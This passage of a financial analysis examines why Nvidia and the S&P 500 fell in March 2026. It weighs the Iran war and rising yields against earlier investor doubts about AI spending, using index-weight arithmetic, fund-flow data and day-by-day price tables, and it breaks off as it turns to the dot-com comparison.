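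The threat to chipmaking was harder to measure. Qatar produces much of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and Taiwan and South Korea, where most advanced chips are made, import nearly all their fuel. A long closure of the strait could have caused shortages of helium and fuel. Zawya reported that on 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to target the operations of 18 American companies in the region, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Intel. Some factories may have struggled to get supplies, but Nvidia still sold $81.6 billion of products in the quarter to April, more than the $78.0 billion it had forecast just before the war.

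Higher yields could also have discouraged companies from building data centers, a risk that Choe (2026) raised in *Mystery NASDAQ selloff adds tension into a make-or-break week*, but the effect was probably small. Under the earlier assumptions about the $650 billion of planned capex, raising the required return by 0.4 points means the companies need about $4 billion more revenue a year, on top of $325 billion. The four big spenders still raised their spending plans in April.

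Finally, expensive fuel leaves households with less to spend on devices and on the products that Google and Meta advertise. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment fell to 53.3 in March, according to CME Group. But analysts had raised their 2026 earnings estimates for the S&P 500 since the war began, John Canally of TIAA Wealth Management said in S&P Global's *Major US stock indexes fall over 5% in March* (2026). The measurable damage in March was therefore to the price investors would pay for expected profits, though analysts can be slow to cut their forecasts.

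### Why big technology companies were not a refuge

Many investors had expected large technology companies to hold up well in a crisis. Krauskopf noted that they had strong earnings, solid finances and few serious rivals. They also used little oil, and businesses don't usually cancel their Microsoft software because oil shipments from the Gulf are disrupted. King Lip, chief strategist at BakerAvenue Wealth Management, argued that their earnings growth would be especially attractive if expensive energy slowed the rest of the economy.

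That reasoning was mostly about profits, and on profits it held up. In earlier scares, falling yields had also protected the shares. When frightened investors buy Treasuries, yields fall, which raises the present value of distant profits and supports the shares of fast-growing companies. In March yields rose, so the shares lacked this protection when investors were counting on it.

Bonds and precious metals, which investors often hold as protection, fell too. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Reels as Iran War Shatters Its Portfolio Defenses* (2026) described bonds falling along with shares, and the 30-year yield rising towards 5%. Gold, the traditional haven in wartime, lost 14% in the month to 27 March, while silver lost 25% and a broad index of American bonds lost 2.5%. The technology sector lost 6.3%, less than half as much as gold. The dollar strengthened, and energy was the only sector of the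 S&P 500 to rise, because its companies were selling oil at much higher prices.

Some investors probably sold technology shares simply because the shares were easy to sell. After three years of gains, big technology companies were "the first and easiest source of cash," Matt Orton of Raymond James Investment Management told Krauskopf. An investor who wants to take less risk can sell a billion dollars of Nvidia shares in a day with little effect on the price, which is impossible with most smaller companies. Investors also find it less painful to sell shares that have risen than to sell at a loss when the price is at its lowest.

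This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since price data does not show why investors sold. The fall in gold fits it, because gold had also risen a great deal and is easy to sell. But the fall fits the interest-rate explanation equally well, because gold pays no interest and so becomes less attractive when real yields rise.

The companies had also become less like havens, because the big spenders had committed most of their cash to data centers, leaving less to spare in a crisis. Investors who already doubted that spending had little reason to buy their shares for safety.

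### Oil and yields after March

A ceasefire in April lifted shares, but it did not bring a lasting fall in oil prices. Brent closed at $112.10 on 18 May, according to Reuters' *Oil prices rise 3% to two-week high on Iran war supply concerns* (2026), almost the same price as on 27 March. By around 20 May the 10-year yield was 0.70 points above its pre-war level, compared with about 0.5 points in late March, and the real yield was 0.46 points above, compared with about 0.4. Nvidia nevertheless set a record on 24 April, and the S&P 500 set one in early June.

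Oil fell during negotiations in June and rose again later in the summer. The 10-year Treasury yield passed 5% in September for the first time since 2023, according to *Spiking oil prices jolt U.S. bond yields past 5%* (Ma, 2026). The Fed raised rates that month, according to *Treasury Yields Slip And Brent CDrude Hits $100 As Stocks Rebound* (Prior, 2026). The traders who had bet in March on a rate increase were right.

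On 2 December Brent crude was at $95.43, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reported that the 10-year yield was 5.08% and that traders saw another rate rise the following week as almost certain. Yet the S&P 500 closed at 7,401, about 16% above its 27 March level and 8% above its pre-war close.

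The simple formula would not have predicted this. The 10-year real yield averaged 2.64% in September, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), 0.92 points higher than just before the war. Adding that increase to a gap of 4.0 points would lower the P/E by 19%. High oil prices and high yields were not enough on their own to keep shares down.

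Rising profits are part of the answer, but the reasons for high yields had also changed. Econbrowser's *Yield Curve Steepening* (2026) found in June that expected inflation was back at its pre-war level and suggested that a busier economy was increasing demand for credit. If yields rise because the economy is growing faster, companies' profits should grow faster too, and the gap in the formula may hardly widen. On 1 December, strong figures for job openings and manufacturing helped push the 10-year yield back above 5%, according to 凤凰网's *美联储加息预期全面引爆，10年期美债收益率重新升破5%* (2026).

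By July AI companies were contributing to higher yields. Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026) attributed the recent rise to global tensions and heavy borrowing by the government and companies building AI. High yields in the second half of the year therefore partly reflected those companies' spending and were a poor measure of the war's effect on their shares.

The danger to oil supplies had also become more familiar. Five tankers struck mines in or near the strait on 30 November and 1 December, but Gulf shipping had largely recovered from the earlier disruption, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026), and analysts at the bank ING expected a growing oil surplus in 2027. In late March, nobody knew how long the strait would stay closed or how much worse the war would get. That uncertainty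 probably hurt technology shares at least as much as the 0.4-point rise in real yields, which would explain why the shares could recover while yields stayed high.

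## How a few large companies moved the whole index

The war and higher yields hurt most American shares in March, but some companies have far more weight than others in the S&P 500. At the close on 19 March 2026, Nvidia made up 7.12% of the index, according to US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Sector* (2026). That was almost twice the weight of the energy sector, the only one to gain in March.

### Weight times return

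The S&P 500 weights companies by float-adjusted market value (US500, *S&P 500 Companies By Weight*, 2026). This measure leaves out shares that rarely trade, such as a founder's long-term stake. A company's weight is its adjusted market value divided by the total for the whole index.

The index's return on any day is the sum of its companies' returns, each multiplied by the company's weight at the previous close. One company's part in the day's move is therefore

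contribution = weight × return

If the shares of a company with a 7% weight in the index fall 10%, the index falls 0.7%. General Motors had a weight of 0.11%, so even if its shares had become worthless, the index would have lost only about 0.1%.

Krauskopf reported that the technology sector and the Magnificent Seven each made up about a third of the index at the end of March. The two groups overlap because Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to both. Together they made up about 47% of the index, based on US500's weights.

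The ten largest companies made up about 39% of the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants* put their share at almost 40% in mid-2025, a level not seen since the mid-1960s.

### The arithmetic of 26 March

The S&P 500 fell 1.74% on Thursday 26 March, according to Newbery's *Stock Market Today, March 26* (2026). The table shows how much of the fall came from Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta. Most of the price changes come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Alphabet has two classes of shares in the index, one of which fell 3.1% and the other 3.4%. Randewich (2026) gave the 3.4% figure for the company.

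| | Weight | Return on the day | Contribution (points) | Share of the index's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.12% | −4.16% | −0.30 | 17% |
| Alphabet | 6.16% | −3.2% | −0.20 | 11% |
| Meta | 2.55% | −7.92% | −0.20 | 12% |
| The three together | 15.83% | −4.4% | −0.70 | 40% |
| All other companies | 84.17% | −1.2% | −1.04 | 60% |

The weights are a week old, but this hardly matters. If Nvidia's true weight was 7.5%, its contribution was 0.31 points instead of 0.30.

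Three companies with 16% of the index therefore accounted for 40% of its loss. That figure overstates their importance a little, because they would probably have fallen that day even without problems of their own. If they had fallen 1.2%, like the rest of the index, the S&P 500 would also have lost 1.2%. Their steeper declines added about half a percentage point to the index's fall, or 29% of the day's loss.

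The equal-weighted S&P 500, which gives every company a weight of about 0.2%, fell 1.0% that day, about 0.7 points less than the ordinary index. At that weight, Nvidia's drop would have lowered the equal-weighted index by less than 0.01 points, so the 1.0% fall shows that the selling reached well beyond the largest companies. Energy shares rose 1.6%, but this added only 0.06 points to the ordinary index, a fifth of what Nvidia's drop subtracted.

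A month earlier, Nvidia had affected the index much more. On 26 February, the day after its results, the S&P 500 fell 0.5% even though most stocks rose, according to AM 920 The Answer's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 2/26/2026* (2026). Nvidia's weight was then roughly 7.4%, so its 5.5% fall took about 0.4 percentage points off the index, or three quarters of the loss.

### Whether technology led the market down

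Technology led the market down over the first quarter, but almost all of its extra decline came before the war. The next table uses returns, including dividends, from YCharts' *Monthly Market Wrap* (2026). The pre-war figures are calculated from the other two columns of returns, since the middle two columns compound to give the last. The sector and style figures are for index-tracking funds, whose returns can differ slightly from those of the official indexes.

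| | 1 January to 27 February | 27 February to 31 March | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.7% | −5.0% | −4.3% |
| Technology | −3.6% | −4.1% | −7.6% |
| Financials | −6.1% | −3.5% | −9.4% |
| Industrials | +14.2% | −8.5% | +4.6% |
| Energy | +25.1% | +10.3% | +37.9% |
| Large growth companies | −4.9% | −5.2% | −9.8% |
| Large value companies | +7.2% | −4.9% | +2.0% |

Financial shares fell further than technology shares over the quarter, but they have a much smaller weight in the index. Technology began the year at about 34% of the index, so its 7.6% fall lowered the index by about 2.6 percentage points, well over half of the total loss.

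Technology shares did not all move together before the war. Ganti (2026) reported in *Return of the Macro* that by 19 March, an index of software companies had fallen 20% since the start of the year, while one of chipmakers had risen 2%. Investors feared that AI would replace some companies' software. Ganti also found that dispersion, a measure of how differently the shares in the index perform, peaked on 27 February, the last session before the attack, and then fell as shares began to move together.

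Technology no longer led the market down after the attack. The sector had fallen nearly 8% by 30 March, in line with the index, according to Krauskopf. The rebound of 31 March cut that loss roughly in half and left technology slightly ahead of the index. Schwab (2026) put the sector's weight at 32.4% at the end of February. Technology therefore contributed about 1.3 points of the index's 5.0-point loss, or 27%, which is less than its share of the index.

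Adding the sectors that contain Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Tesla to technology barely changes the result. Communication services lost 5.8% and consumer discretionary lost 6.6%. Weighted together, the three sectors fell about 4.9%, almost exactly as much as the index. Growth and value companies also fell by nearly the same amount as each other in March, after their returns had differed by 12 percentage points over the previous two months.

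Energy stocks rose 10.3% in March but made up only 3.5% of the S&P 500, so they added less than 0.4 percentage points to the index's return. Without them, the index would have lost about 5.5%.

### How selling spreads

Some funds sell because prices have become more volatile, whatever their managers think about AI or Iran. A volatility-control fund aims to keep the size of its swings steady, and a simple version follows this rule:

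share of the fund in stocks = target volatility ÷ measured volatility

Suppose a $10 billion fund targets 10% volatility and the market's measured volatility is 16%. The fund holds 62.5% of its money in stocks. If market volatility rises to 21%, the fund can hold only 47.6%, so it has to sell about $1.5 billion of shares, almost a quarter of its holding.

The two volatility figures are close to the real ones. The S&P 500's one-month volatility reached about 21%, more than five points above its 20-year median, according to Kitco's *Volatility-linked funds put March US stock selling spree in the rearview mirror* (2026). Citadel Securities' *April Capitulation Checklist* listed volatility-control funds among the rule-based strategies that had reduced their risk.

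Trend-following funds, often called CTAs, sell when prices drop below markers such as their 200-day average. By 26 March the main American indexes were all below their 200-day averages. Selling by either kind of fund can push prices down further, which raises volatility, strengthens the downward trend and leads to more selling.

Banks estimate these sales with models because they can't see every fund's trades. Nomura estimated about $108 billion in sales from the start of March to early April, AllMind reported. Goldman Sachs put sales by similar funds at about $240 billion in a month, according to Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), but that figure covered shares worldwide.

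Nomura's estimate is equivalent to $4 billion to $5 billion per trading day. Investors traded about $31 billion of Nvidia's shares alone on 30 March, so the volatility and trend funds were probably too small to have caused the fall. They could still have made it worse, particularly on days when few investors wanted to buy.

Borrowing can also force sales. Hedge funds' positions, counting bets on both rising and falling prices, were worth about 3.1 times their investors' capital at the end of March, close to a record, according to Goldman figures in Sen and Zhen (2026). If a fund with $1 billion of capital and $3.1 billion of positions loses $50 million, it has to reduce its positions by about $155 million to keep the same ratio. Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management blamed "forced de-risking" for some of March's losses. His opinion is informed, but the data doesn't show how many sales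 were forced.

Index funds spread selling in a simpler way. When an investor withdraws $1,000 from an S&P 500 fund, the fund sells about $71 of Nvidia, $62 of Apple, $1 of General Motors and so on. A scare about oil can therefore lead investors with no opinion of Nvidia to sell its shares. But proportional selling doesn't explain why large companies would fall further than small ones, because although the fund sells more of Nvidia, Nvidia also has far more shares and buyers.

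### Who was selling in March

Ordinary fund investors sold early in the month and bought near the bottom. The weekly figures below come from the data firm LSEG Lipper, as reported in The Financial Express' *Global equity funds post first outflow in eight weeks* (2026) and in three reports by Dogra: *US equity fund outflows surge as investors dial down rate cut expectations* (2026), *US equity funds rebound with strongest inflows in four months* (2026) and a later one.

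| Week ending | All US equity funds | Large-company funds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | −$21.9bn | – |
| 18 March | −$24.8bn | −$36.1bn |
| 25 March | +$37.2bn | +$45.1bn |
| 1 April | +$7.1bn | +$14.7bn |

The week to 11 March also brought withdrawals. The big inflow came after Trump postponed strikes on Iran's power plants and just before the market fell on 26 March. Investors still added more money than they withdrew during the following week, which included all three days of Nvidia's slide to its March low. Weekly totals may not show withdrawals on the worst days, but they do not support the idea that a rush out of funds caused the late-March losses.

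Investors withdrew $1.45 billion from technology funds in the week to 25 March, while large-company funds took in $45.1 billion. If those large-company funds held technology shares in the same proportion as the index, about $14 billion of the new money went into the sector, roughly ten times what the technology funds lost.

Professional investors were more pessimistic. Hedge funds sold shares worldwide at the fastest pace in 13 years, mainly through short sales, according to Goldman Sachs data in Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Bail From Global Stocks at Fastest Pace in 13 Years* (2026). A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.

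Many hedge funds shorted exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of shares but trade like a single share. Short positions in American ETFs grew 17% in March, Bloomberg reported. Dealers who take the other side of these trades often protect themselves by selling the shares in the basket, so a bet on the war can also lead dealers to sell Nvidia shares.

The same data casts some doubt on Matt Orton's theory that investors sold big technology companies because they were the easiest source of cash. Walter Todd of Greenwood Capital suggested a similar explanation to Krauskopf as a possibility. Neither strategist had figures on who had sold or why.

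Hedge funds bought more technology, media and telecom shares than they sold in March, for the first time in four months. They did so by closing short positions, which is a sign of less pessimism rather than enthusiasm. They sold industrial, materials and financial companies most heavily.

The theory fits the last full week of March better, when technology was among the sectors hedge funds sold most, according to investingLive's *Global stocks see biggest selling in a year* (2026). It may therefore hold for the days when Nvidia fell fastest but not for the month as a whole. It may also describe pension funds and other investors whose trades Goldman doesn't see.

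Bank of America's monthly survey covered 210 fund managers between 6 and 12 March, Mace News' *BofA Global Research Fund Manager Survey* reported. Their average cash holding rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, the biggest jump since March 2020. They were still fairly optimistic about shares. Managers who held more shares than their benchmark outnumbered those who held fewer by 37 percentage points, down from 48 in February.

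Only 9% of fund managers called the Magnificent Seven technology companies the market's most crowded trade, down from 54% in December, according to Jackson's *Fund managers' stagflation bets rise as sentiment falls to six-month low* (2026). But 35% named semiconductor shares, so many managers thought chipmakers were more exposed if investors began to sell.

The share of managers who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk fell from 25% in February to 10%, while the share who named geopolitical conflict rose from 14% to 37%. Managers could name only the single biggest risk, so they may still have been worried about AI. A war can become the bigger risk without making an AI bubble any less likely.

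## How much of the fall the war and the AI doubts each explain

Nvidia's shares lost $41.87 between the October record and 30 March, and $29.85 of that, about 71%, came before the attack on Iran. The net loss after the attack came in three trading sessions at the end of March. Almost all of the S&P 500's loss, by contrast, came after the attack. By March fund managers had come to worry more about the war than about an AI bubble, but most of Nvidia's fall had already happened.

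### Two explanations

Many reports in late March treated the fall as a war shock. Bloomberg described declines "sparked by the Iran war" that were turning into a rout. Doug Beath of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute blamed "the fog of war" in Reuters' *Wall Street slumps as Middle East uncertainty spooks investors* (2026). On this view, the companies were sound. Analysts were still raising their profit forecasts, and bonds and Bitcoin were falling along with shares, which doubts about AI would not easily explain. Capital Economics, a research firm, thought a long conflict could push the S&P 500 down to 6,000, but it expected the AI build-out to continue and valuations to recover later in the year, according to *The Iran war turned Mag 7 stocks into dip-buying bait* (Roytburg, 2026).

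Others thought the war had worsened a decline that began with doubts about AI. Domm (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon* that investors were already selling big technology shares before the attack because they feared overspending and an AI bubble. Sam Stovall of CFRA Research told Domm that the bubble had "started leaking enthusiasm" when technology shares peaked in late October.

Both sides of the debate accepted that the war hurt share prices in March, but they disagreed about what Nvidia's shares would have done without it. If the war was the main cause, most of the loss should have come after the attack, and good news about peace should have reversed it.

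### Before and after the attack

The table uses Stock Alarm's prices for 2026 and splits the fall at two dates, the pre-war close and Wednesday 25 March. The S&P 500 closed at 6,890.59 on the day of Nvidia's record, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 10/29/2025* (2025), and at 6,878.88 on the last day before the attack, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/27/2026* (2026).

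| Period | Nvidia's price | Change | Share of Nvidia's total loss | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct to 27 Feb | $207.04 to $177.19 | −$29.85 (−14.4%) | 71.3% | −0.2% |
| 27 Feb to 25 Mar | $177.19 to $178.68 | +$1.49 (+0.8%) | −3.6% | −4.2% |
| 25 Mar to 30 Mar | $178.68 to $165.17 | −$13.51 (−7.6%) | 32.3% | −3.8% |
| Whole period | $207.04 to $165.17 | −$41.87 (−20.2%) | 100% | −7.9% |

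Almost four weeks into the war, Nvidia's shares were still $1.49 above their prewar price. They then fell $13.51 over the next three sessions, leaving a net wartime loss of $12.02, or 29% of the total fall.

Dollar figures slightly exaggerate the early losses, because a dollar was a smaller part of the price when the price was higher. Logarithms correct for this:

−0.226 = −0.156 − 0.070

The first number on the right is the change before the attack, and the second is the change after it. By this measure, 69% of the fall came before the war.

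The starting date matters more. Counting from the record close includes four months of AI doubts but only one of war. From 25 February, just before Nvidia's results, to 30 March, the shares lost $30.39, of which $18.37, or 60%, came in the two sessions before the attack.

Some of the pre-war loss may also have come from fear of war. WTOP reported that oil prices were rising on 27 February because of tension between the United States and Iran, but it also blamed the day's stock losses on a poor inflation report and selling of companies that AI might hurt. Nvidia fell $7.70, or 4.2%, that day. Attributing that whole drop to the war would cut the pre-war share to 53%, but this surely overstates the war's effect, since the S&P 500 fell only 0.4%.

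The net figure could understate the war's effect in another way, because Nvidia's shares had climbed to $186.03 by 11 March. If they would have stayed there in peacetime, the war explains the $20.86 they lost afterwards, which is half of the total fall. Reasonable assumptions therefore put the pre-war share between a half and 70%.

Nvidia's December low supports the AI explanation, because there was no war with Iran to cause it. The lowest close that month was $170.94, only $5.77 above the March low, so the shares had already lost 86% of what they would lose by 30 March. They then recovered a good part of that loss, but had given up nearly all of the recovery by 5 February. The war pushed them a little below the level they had reached in December and February.

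### The worries from November to February

The split above is stronger evidence that the war didn't cause the earlier losses than that AI doubts did, because other factors could have contributed before the war. Estimating the effect of the doubts also requires looking at the news from those months.

Bank of England officials and the head of the International Monetary Fund had both warned of a possible bubble by the day Nvidia passed $5 trillion, at the peak, according to OPB's *AI chipmaker Nvidia is the first $5 trillion company* (2025). Within nine days the shares had dropped 16% from their intraday high to their intraday low. Wong (2025), in *Nvidia Technical*, blamed high valuations, fears of an AI bubble and the sale of entire stakes by two prominent shareholders, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Peter Thiel's hedge fund.

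On 19 November Nvidia reported results well above expectations, and the next day its shares fell 3.15%. Edwards (2025), in *Why Nvidia is being punished for delivering a blockbuster earnings report*, attributed the fall to investors taking profits, as the shares were still up more than 31% for the year, nearly three times the gain of the S&P 500. That may well be right, in which case some of the autumn loss was due to neither the war nor doubts about AI.

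Investors questioned the spending itself after the January and February results. Microsoft's shares fell 10.0% on 29 January, the day after its report, from $481.63 to $433.50, according to Stock Alarm. Shares in the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices, which had doubled in a year, fell 17.3% on 4 February even though the company beat forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that more than twice as many S&P 500 stocks rose as fell that day, so the problem was with technology companies rather than the whole market.

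By 12 February Amazon and Microsoft were both in bear markets, at 23% and 27% below their highs for the year, according to Bleeker in *Amazon and Microsoft Enter Bear Markets*. Bleeker blamed capital spending more than earnings. Nvidia was roughly flat for the year. The bank UBS had downgraded technology shares on 10 February. It calculated that capital spending would take almost all of the big spenders' operating cash flow, compared with a ten-year average of 40%, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*.

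Investors also sold shares in companies they thought AI might replace. Anthropic released tools for lawyers and financial researchers, and shares in companies that served those professions plunged. Insurance brokers fell after the release of a program tied to OpenAI, and wealth managers after one from the startup Altruist. Logistics companies fell after an announcement by a former karaoke company with quarterly sales below $2 million. On 12 February the S&P 500 lost 1.6% as this selling spread, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026). Software and cybersecurity companies were among the biggest losers on 23 February, though WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) also blamed new tariffs for the index's 1% fall that day.

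Investors feared that AI would be powerful enough to ruin whole industries, and also that the companies building it would earn too little. These fears can both be true if AI developers compete hard enough on price, because their customers then get most of the benefit, while the old software companies lose their business and the owners of the data centers earn a poor return. Julia Wang of Nomura International Wealth Management saw a contradiction, telling Bloomberg Television that the two "can't be true at the same time."

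Doubts about AI spending bear much more directly on Nvidia than the fear that AI will replace existing software. Software that replaces lawyers' tools needs many chips to run, so an investor who sold shares in legal publishers in February had no obvious reason to sell Nvidia too. On 26 February, when Nvidia fell 5.5% after its results, software shares rose, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 2/26/2026* (2026). The software selloff shows how nervous investors were about AI, but it is weak evidence that they doubted Nvidia's sales.

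Much of the money that left technology went into other shares. Domm described the popularity of "HALO" (heavy assets, low obsolescence) stocks, companies with physical assets that would be hard for AI to disrupt. This is how Nvidia could fall 14% before the war while the S&P 500 barely changed.

### Three sessions in late March

Nvidia's stock had risen slightly during the war before three trading sessions turned that gain into a loss. News about the war was bad in all three sessions, but many other things also happened on those days.

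| Session | Nvidia | Microsoft | S&P 500 | War news | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 26 Mar | −4.2% | −1.4% | −1.7% | Iran dismisses the American ceasefire proposal | Investors react to verdicts against Meta and Alphabet; memory-chip shares fall after TurboQuant |
| Fri 27 Mar | −2.2% | −2.5% | −1.7% | New strikes on Iran; Brent settles at $112.57 | Software shares reach their lowest level since April 2025 |
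| Mon 30 Mar | −1.4% | +0.6% | −0.4% | American crude passes $100 | Micron falls almost 10%; Treasury yields fall |

The verdicts came from the first two trials among a growing number of lawsuits accusing social-media companies of harming children. Juries found Meta liable in both, Randewich reported, and one jury also found against Google. The penalties were small compared with the companies' profits, according to Newsday (2026), but the verdicts could encourage more lawsuits, and investors feared that Meta might have to overhaul its advertising business. Both companies planned to appeal, Webull reported.

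The verdicts had little to do with chips. They could eventually reduce Meta's advertising revenue and leave it less to spend on Nvidia's systems, but that was a distant prospect on 26 March. They mattered more for the S&P 500. The falls in Meta and Alphabet took about 0.4 percentage points off the index that day, so even if the verdicts caused both falls entirely, they explain less than a quarter of its 1.74% loss.

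Even the cause of Meta's 8% drop is unclear. The jury in the social-media addiction trial reached its verdict on Wednesday, but the shares of both companies held fairly steady that day. They fell on Thursday, when hopes of a ceasefire also collapsed. Investors may have taken until then to react to the lawsuits, or they may have been selling anyway and chosen the companies with the worst news.

Monday's explanations differed even more. Associated Press' *Stocks swing through another shaky day as oil prices keep climbing* (2026) blamed oil and uncertainty about the war. ChartMill's *Chips Down, Ackman Up* blamed TurboQuant, Google's memory-saving method, for the day's chip losses, with the main index of chip shares down 4.2% and Micron down more than 30% over eight sessions. According to Webull, the S&P 500 was up 0.7% at midday, after Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called inflation expectations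 "well-anchored" and bond yields fell. The index lost that gain by the close.

ChartMill's explanation better fits the moves in chip shares on Monday, since the whole market barely fell and Microsoft rose. But TurboQuant was six days old by then. If worries about chips caused all of Nvidia's $2.35 loss on Monday, the war would account for a net loss of $9.67, or 23% of the total fall.

Economists can sometimes isolate the effect of a piece of news by comparing prices in the minutes before and after it comes out. This works for President Trump's announcement of talks on Monday 23 March, because stock futures jumped at once. Nvidia opened 2.6% higher that morning and closed up 1.7%, so war news did move its shares. There was no such moment for the news of 26 to 30 March, because investors had already known about the verdicts and TurboQuant for at least a day, and the signals about a ceasefire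 kept changing. A daily closing price combines the effects of all this news, and reporters who must explain the day's move by evening usually choose the biggest story.

### Nvidia, Microsoft and the index

Nvidia fell slightly less than the market after the attack. It should have fallen further than the market if investors had used the war as a reason to abandon AI. The S&P 500's levels for 25 and 30 March come from the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/26/2026* (2026) and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026).

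| | Pre-war close to 25 Mar | 25 Mar to 30 Mar | Pre-war close to 30 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +0.8% | −7.6% | −6.8% |
| Microsoft | −5.5% | −3.3% | −8.6% |
| S&P 500 | −4.2% | −3.8% | −7.8% |

Nvidia's stock did not follow the market down for almost four weeks, then fell twice as fast as the S&P 500, a change the monthly figures don't show. Had it only matched the index over the last three sessions, it would have lost about $6.73 instead of $13.51.

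Nvidia's shares usually swing more than the index, which may explain the other half of that loss more simply than new doubts about AI. Late in March, they swung more in both directions. Between 20 and 25 March, when investors hoped for peace talks, Nvidia rose 3.5% and the S&P 500 rose 1.3%. A stock that gains more than twice as much as the market when investors are hopeful can lose twice as much on bad days without any bad news of its own.

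This also makes the calm of early March harder to explain. If Nvidia had moved twice as much as the index throughout, it would have fallen about 15% between the pre-war close and 30 March, but it fell only 6.8%. The shares may have held up for most of the month because they looked cheap, having just dropped 9.4% in two days while analysts were raising their forecasts. If so, the war pushed the shares down by more than the net loss of $12, and buyers attracted by the lower price offset part of the fall.

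Microsoft is a useful comparison because it was one of the companies doing the spending. Its shares fell 18.5% between 28 January, just before its results, and the pre-war close, while Nvidia's fell 7.5%. From 28 January to 30 March Microsoft lost $122.67 a share, and 72% of that loss came before the attack. The similarity to Nvidia's 71% is partly a coincidence of the starting dates, but both stocks lost less during the month of war than in the period before it.

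Microsoft fell less than the index in the last three sessions. If new doubts about AI spending had caused Nvidia's slide, they should have hit Microsoft at least as hard. The selling was concentrated in chipmakers, Meta and Alphabet, which fits the chip news and the verdicts better than a general loss of confidence in data centers.

Microsoft's fall is harder to interpret, though, because it sells software as well as renting out computing. Investors who sold its shares in February might have feared that its spending would never pay off or that AI would replace its products. Nvidia fell about as much as the Magnificent Seven as a group, which suggests a cause that big technology companies shared. Between 29 October and 26 March, a fund that holds all seven fell 17%, according to Randewich, and Nvidia fell 17.3%.

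### What happened when peace looked likely

If the war had hurt Nvidia more than the market, good news about the war should also have lifted Nvidia more. Three days in the following week and a half are a test of this.

On 31 March investors were reacting to a report that Trump was willing to end the campaign even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed largely closed, according to The Standard's *Wall Street soars as traders bet on potential war off ramp*. Hopes grew on 1 April, though some of the encouraging signals were already disputed, according to KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 4/1/2026* (2026). Culp and Agarwal (2026) reported in *US STOCKS-Wall Street ends sharply higher on US-Iran ceasefire* that the market opened on 8 April to news of a two-week, Pakistan-brokered ceasefire.

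| Date | Nvidia | Microsoft | Chip index | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Mar | +5.6% | +3.1% | +6.2% | +2.9% |
| 1 Apr | +0.8% | −0.2% | – | +0.7% |
| 8 Apr | +2.2% | +0.5% | +6.3% | +2.5% |

Nvidia rose almost twice as much as the index on the first of these days, about as much on the second, and slightly less on the day of the ceasefire.

The rally on 31 March is the best evidence that the war caused the fall. Nvidia's shares regained $9.23 that day, more than three quarters of their net wartime loss. Nine of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose and energy shares fell, as would be expected if investors thought oil would flow again. But there was also good AI news that day. Nvidia announced a $2 billion investment in the chip designer Marvell, whose shares rose 12%, and CoreWeave secured an $8.5 billion loan to expand its AI computing.

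Nvidia probably rose only slightly on 8 April because it had little left to recover, rather than because the war had never mattered much to it. The shares had fallen for three sessions and recovered in three more, closing at $177.39 on 2 April, 20 cents above their pre-war close. On the eve of the ceasefire, Nvidia was 0.5% above its pre-war close, while the S&P 500 was still 3.8% below its own. Companies that the war had hurt more, such as airlines, cruise operators and homebuilders, gained the most on 8 April.

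After the ceasefire rally, the S&P 500 stood at 6,782.81 (WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 4/8/2026*, 2026), 1.4% below its pre-war close. Nvidia stood at $182.08, 2.8% above its pre-war close but 12% below its October record. Relief about the war had therefore reversed Nvidia's wartime losses but only a little of its earlier decline. Microsoft remained 22% below its price of 28 January.

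However, Nvidia set a new record on 24 April, only about two weeks after the ceasefire. If doubts about AI had caused most of the fall, they faded quickly once the war stopped dominating the news. The war may therefore have both caused losses and delayed a recovery like those that followed the December and February lows.

### How the war and the doubts may have combined

All these calculations treat the war and the AI doubts as causing separate losses that add up to the whole fall, but the two may have acted together. Suppose the war would have reduced the share price of a company that nobody doubted by 3%. For Nvidia, 3% of the pre-war close would be about $5 of its $12 net wartime loss. The other $7 would have occurred only because investors were already uneasy about AI when the war began, and there is no correct way to assign it to one cause or the other.

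Investors could easily have become less patient in this way, because spending that pays off in five years is easier to accept when the next six months look safe. The war made the near future much less certain and raised the return on government bonds for people who preferred not to wait. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told Randewich that market enthusiasm had eroded since the fighting began and would not return overnight even if the fighting ended.

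The combination could also have helped Nvidia. Shares that have already fallen 14% may attract buyers in a crisis, and the shareholders most likely to panic may have already sold. Nvidia's rise in the first weeks of the war is easier to explain this way than by investors losing patience.

Comparing how investors reacted to the same spending plan in peace and in war would help tell these possibilities apart, but none of the four big spenders reported quarterly results between the attack on Iran and the end of March. By the time they raised their plans in late April, Nvidia's shares had already recovered.

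## What the comparison with the dot-com crash shows

Investors who feared that AI spending would end badly usually had the dot-com boom in mind. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite fell 78%, and shares in Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that carried internet traffic, fell 89%. Nvidia was likewise the main equipment seller in an investment boom in 2026, but its shares were far cheaper relative to its profits than Cisco's had been. Cisco's crash came from a falling valuation, but a crash that large at Nvidia would have to come mostly from falling profits.

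### Internet and telecom investment, 1995 to 2002

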